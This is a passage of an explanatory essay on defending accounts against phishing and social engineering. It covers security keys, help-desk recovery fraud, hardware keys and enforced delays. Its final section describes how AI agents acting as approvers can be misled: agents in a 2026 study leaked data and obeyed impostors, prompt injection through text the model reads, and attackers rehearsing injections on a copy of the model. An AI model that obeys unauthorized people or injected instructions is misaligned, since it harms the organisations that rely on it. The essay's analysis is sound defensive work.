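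Better training might make employees less likely to fall for phishing. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* reports that three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the training material. People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later phishing emails than people who saw one but didn't finish it, though those who finished may already have been more careful. But attackers can also improve their emails, and by 2024 AI systems had already matched human experts at writing them.

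The trial also didn't measure whether training made people more likely to report suspicious emails. More reporting may be the better reason to train them, since one report can protect everyone else.

### Why a false site gets nothing from a security key

Phishing-resistant authentication changes the login instead of the person. The device answers only the genuine site, so the user has no secret to type into a false one. The device may be a security key, which is a small gadget that plugs into a computer, or a phone or laptop holding a passkey, which is the same kind of credential in software or a built-in chip. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current web standard, describes a process that works roughly like this:

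1. When an employee registers, her device creates a pair of linked keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one.
2. Each time she logs in, the site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
3. Her browser checks the address of the site it is actually connected to, and the device looks for a key that belongs to that site.
4. She approves the login with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
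5. The device signs the challenge and the site's address together, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

Suppose she follows a link to a perfect copy of the company's login page and believes it is real. Her browser still reads the false address, and the device has no key for that address, so it produces no signature. Relaying a challenge from the real site wouldn't help the attacker. *WebAuthn Level 3* explains that the signature covers the address of the site that requested it, so the real site would reject a signature made for the false one.

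A one-time code gives much less protection than a security key, because the employee can read the code and type it anywhere. With the key, she has nothing to read out to the caller, even if she wants to help. She also no longer has to judge whether the page is genuine, because the browser checks the page's address against the one registered for the key, however persuasive the page looks.

This relies on the browser and the device working properly. A site's owner can also let one passkey work on a list of a few related domains, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Whoever maintains that list is therefore a keyholder, because they decide where the passkey works.

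### One campaign, two companies

In July 2022 employees of Twilio, which sends text messages on behalf of other companies, received texts that appeared to come from their IT department and linked to copies of the company's login page. According to Twilio's incident report (2022), some employees entered their credentials, and the attackers used them to reach internal systems. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers five days later. The intrusion affected 209 business customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's login app.

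On 20 July, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received very similar texts within a minute, and three of them entered their passwords (Cloudflare, 2022). The attacker tried to log in with those passwords but couldn't get past the security keys that Cloudflare required for every application. Evidence from the attacker's server showed that he had also targeted Twilio.

The comparison between the two companies isn't a controlled experiment. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts almost at once, and within a few minutes the security team had confirmed that the fake site was blocked and warned everyone. Twilio may have been slower for reasons unrelated to its logins.

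The three employees are better evidence than the comparison, because the attackers deceived them, used the credentials they gave up, and still failed. The false page also asked for a one-time code, and the employees might well have entered that too if Cloudflare had used one. Cloudflare sells security products and had an interest in telling this story, but the credentials the attackers collected also show that at least three of its employees fell for the texts (Krebs on Security, 2022). Twilio later gave security keys to all its employees.

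### How many people log in this way

Both sets of false pages imitated the login service Okta. *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025*, by Okta's Fei Liu, found that the share of staff at Okta's customers who used phishing-resistant logins rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in the year to January 2025, though 93% still used a password for at least some logins. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that promotes passkeys, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion passkeys were in use. It also found that 68% of the organisations it surveyed had introduced them for staff or were doing so. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that coverage inside the company had reached 99.97% by July 2026.

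These figures measure adoption and don't show how well accounts are protected. If a company gives everyone a passkey but still lets them log in with a password, an attacker will ask for the password.

Multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, may protect less well against unusual attacks than its overall block rate suggests. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) claims that it can block over 99% of identity-based attacks, but The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks* reports that more than 97% of such attacks target passwords. If 97 of every 100 attacks target passwords and one of the 100 succeeds, that one could be among the other three. The 99% figure is therefore compatible with a third of the attacks that don't target passwords getting through, and a capable attacker would choose those.

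### What a deceived employee can still do

An employee who can't give away her credential can still use it on an attacker's behalf. The fake page that targeted Cloudflare was also set up to install a program to give the attacker control of a visitor's computer, though nobody got that far. Microsoft lists tricking users into running something harmful among the methods that remain effective.

An attacker can also wait until she has logged in. Most sites then store a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page, and a thief who copies it may be able to take over the session. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes newer methods that reduce this risk by making the computer prove that it holds a secret. The guidelines also warn that an attacker could trick someone into adding his device to her account, which would give him a valid credential of his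 own.

A bribed employee can hand over a security key and its PIN, but a credential tied to a device still makes a bribe harder to carry out. NIST is therefore a little too pessimistic when it says that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to stop users who collude with attackers. The developer in the C&M case allegedly sold a login that the buyers could use without him. If he had needed a security key, he would have had to give them the device or do more of the work himself, and either would have made it harder to claim afterwards that someone had stolen his password.

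### The person who replaces a lost key

In April 2025 attackers got into the systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer by impersonation. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told MPs that July that the impersonation was sophisticated and that a third party was involved. According to press reports, the attackers posed as staff and got a help desk to reset a password. Tata Consultancy Services, which ran the help desk, has said that none of its systems or users were compromised. Both accounts could be true, since a help-desk worker can reset a password for an impostor without anyone breaking into the worker's computer.

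Marks and Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks, and the attackers stole customers' personal data. The company estimated that the attack would reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. It later received £100 million from its insurers.

The American company Clorox suffered a similar attack in 2023 and sued the firm that ran its help desk, Cognizant, in 2025. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff reset a password and the second login step for a caller without checking who he was, and it puts its losses at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of services. If the allegation is right, a stronger second step would not have helped, because the help desk would have reset that too.

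A weak recovery process limits how much security keys can protect an account. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in through the login page and an independent 5% chance through account recovery at the help desk. His chance of getting in by at least one route is 9.75%. Security keys might cut the first chance to almost zero, but he would still have about a 5% chance overall. Once a company has introduced security keys, it will usually gain more from improving its recovery process than from buying better keys.

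### What NIST requires before an account comes back

NIST's guidelines, which it wrote for US government services and which other organisations can adopt, define three levels of login security. To restore an account at the middle level, the user must do one of the following:

- Supply two recovery codes from different sources. One might be a code she saved when she opened the account, and the other a code sent to her or to a trusted contact.
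- Supply one recovery code and use a login method that she still has.
- Prove her identity again, if the organisation checked it when she opened the account.

Codes sent by text expire after ten minutes, and codes sent by email after a day. The organisation must also notify the user about every recovery, normally at all the electronic addresses it has for her, so that she can object if she didn't ask for it.

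These rules are much stricter than letting a help-desk worker decide whether a caller sounds right. But a recovery code is a secret that a person can read out over the phone. At the highest level, users must log in with a key that nobody can copy out of its hardware, but most can recover their accounts under the middle level's rules. Only those who originally proved their identity in a supervised, on-site session must pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint comparison, against a sample from that session. An attacker who couldn't get anything useful from a user's security key might still persuade the user to reveal two recovery codes.

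The guidelines also let organisations use other methods, including a conversation with a member of staff, if they analyse the risk and document the method. Staff can therefore still have discretion, unless their organisation chooses not to allow it.

NIST's simplest suggestion, and perhaps its best, is that organisations encourage people to keep at least two ways of logging in. Someone who loses one security key can then use her spare to register a replacement, and nobody has to decide whether she is who she says she is. If most staff have a spare, account recovery becomes rare enough that a company can make it slow and demanding.

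### Keys that nobody can copy

A company can prevent even its most senior employees from extracting a key by generating it inside a tamper-resistant chip or computer that uses the key but never releases it. NIST calls such a key non-exportable. Passkeys that sync between a person's devices don't qualify, because syncing copies the key.

Apple uses hardware like this to protect backups of its customers' stored passwords. A customer who loses all her devices can recover the backup by entering the passcode of one of them. Apple's *Platform Security* guide says that after several wrong guesses she has to contact Apple's support staff for more attempts, and that the hardware destroys its record after the tenth wrong guess. A caller who deceives the support staff can therefore get a few more guesses, but never an eleventh. As with the coded locks on nuclear weapons, ten guesses are very unlikely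 to hit a random six-digit code, though people often choose predictable passcodes.

Someone with the administrators' access cards could have changed these rules by loading new software onto the hardware. Apple therefore destroyed the cards. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, told the Black Hat conference in 2016 that staff had put them through a blender. Since then, no one has been able to bribe or threaten an Apple administrator into using one.

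Outsiders have to take Apple's word that no other cards exist. Apple also writes the software on its customers' phones, and an altered update could in principle record a passcode as someone types it. Destroying the cards was a real gain because it removed one group of keyholders, but the people who can approve such an update are also keyholders, so a human route remains.

The drawback is that some mistakes become permanent. Apple can't repair a fault in the hardware's rules by updating its software, and a customer who guesses wrong ten times loses the backup. The programmer Stefan Thomas became famous in 2021 for forgetting the password to an encrypted drive that held the keys to 7,002 bitcoins. The drive allowed ten guesses, and he had used eight.

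Hardware is also less reliable than a good cipher. In 2023 the company Unciphered claimed it could get past the guess limit on Thomas's model of drive. The following year, researchers found a flaw in the chips of a popular line of security keys. Someone who had expensive equipment and physical possession of a key could use the flaw to copy its secret. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. A cleverer attacker could well find more such flaws, although needing to hold the device rules out most attacks from a distance.

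Whether to accept the risk of losing a key that cannot be copied depends on what the key does. If an employee loses a key that only logs her in, the company can register a new one and no data is lost. But if the company loses the only key that decrypts ten years of contracts, it can never read them again. For the archive, it must either let a group of people restore access, and protect that group, or accept that a fire could destroy the key and make the contracts unreadable.

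### Making everyone wait

A compulsory delay leaves people in charge but stops any of them from acting quickly. The system accepts a request, notifies several people, and waits a fixed time before carrying it out. Any of those people can cancel the request during the delay.

In the early 1870s, American gangs seized bank cashiers at home at night and forced them to open their vaults. James Sargent's time lock, which a bank in Morrison, Illinois, installed in 1874, kept the vault shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right combination. A gang gained nothing by threatening the cashier at midnight, because he couldn't open the vault. The coerced technician in the earlier example needs the same kind of protection.

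Since 2024, iPhones have had a similar optional setting that makes anyone away from familiar places wait an hour before changing the owner's Apple account password. Cloudflare also responded to the 2022 phishing texts by restricting access to websites less than 24 hours old. The fake login page had existed for less than an hour when the texts went out.

A delay works only if someone spots a false request before the delay ends. Suppose the system notifies five people, and each independently has a 40% chance of spotting it. The chance that all five miss it is 0.6^5, or about 8%, compared with 60% if the system notifies only one person. These chances aren't independent over a holiday weekend, when everybody may be away, so a company should count the delay in working days.

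A waiting period does not help if nobody is watching, as happened at the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk. In April 2022 someone publicly proposed a rule change that would send him the project's funds. Emergency changes had to wait one day before taking effect. Nobody stopped him in that time, and he then used borrowed money to outvote everyone else. The project lost about $180 million.

NIST's guidelines require a notice after every account recovery and mention that recovery may involve long waits, but they don't set a minimum wait, so an attacker could finish before the real user reads the notice. Even a one-day delay would make the notice far more useful.

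Letting many people cancel a request is fairly safe, because a cancellation can only keep the barrier shut. The same company might require three people to approve the release of a recovery key and let any one of twenty cancel it. An attacker who bribes one of the twenty could block legitimate requests, which might be serious in an emergency, but couldn't read the files.

Delay works well against a trick, since the account's owner has time to say that she never asked for a reset. It also helps against a bribe if the people who receive the notice aren't part of the scheme. It is less reliable against kidnappers who are willing to wait. The Northern Bank gang held its hostages for about a day, sent the two managers to work as usual, and collected the money that evening. Delay can't protect files that an employee is allowed to open every day, because nobody would accept waiting a day to read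 a contract.

### An AI agent as the approver

A company could replace its help-desk worker with a program that releases a password only after receiving two valid codes. The program wouldn't make an exception for a caller in a hurry, but it also couldn't help an honest employee who had lost both codes, so the company would want something that can handle exceptions. An AI agent could do that, but handling exceptions takes judgement, and an attacker can try to mislead any person or program that exercises it.

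Evidence from 2026 shows that people can mislead such agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie Shapira and colleagues gave AI agents email accounts and control of computers, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Some agents disclosed sensitive information or obeyed people who had no authority over them. One took orders from a researcher using its owner's display name, a mistake very close to the one that help desks make. The study was exploratory and didn't measure how often such attacks work, and companies could configure their agents more carefully. A faulty prompt also misled some agents in AISI's July incident, though nobody was trying to fool them.

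In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that developers may never completely stop attackers from hiding instructions in the text a language model reads, because the model doesn't firmly separate instructions from information. A language model acting as an approver is exposed to this attack, since it has to read what the applicant sends.

Unlike a person, an AI approver doesn't get tired and can't be coerced by threats to its family. Its greatest disadvantage is that an attacker may be able to practise on a copy. A human approver might report a failed attempt, but if the attacker can run the same model himself, nobody reports his failures. He can keep trying until he finds a message that works, even if only one in a thousand does, and then send it to the company. It may fail there, because the company's instructions and records differ from his, but he has still learned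 a great deal without taking any risk. Three copies of one model, used in place of three human approvers, would also share nearly all their weaknesses.

Letting the agent block requests seems safer than letting it approve them. It could compare each request with staff records and past behaviour, and hold unusual ones until a person has reviewed them. An attacker who fools the agent would still have to get past the human approvers. The remaining risk is that the approvers check less carefully because the agent has already checked, much as the second nurse did after hearing the first nurse's answer.

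Someone has to write the agent's instructions, update the model and overrule it when it locks out the finance director by mistake. That person could let an attacker in without speaking to the agent, so the company should also require a second approval and a delay for changes to the agent.
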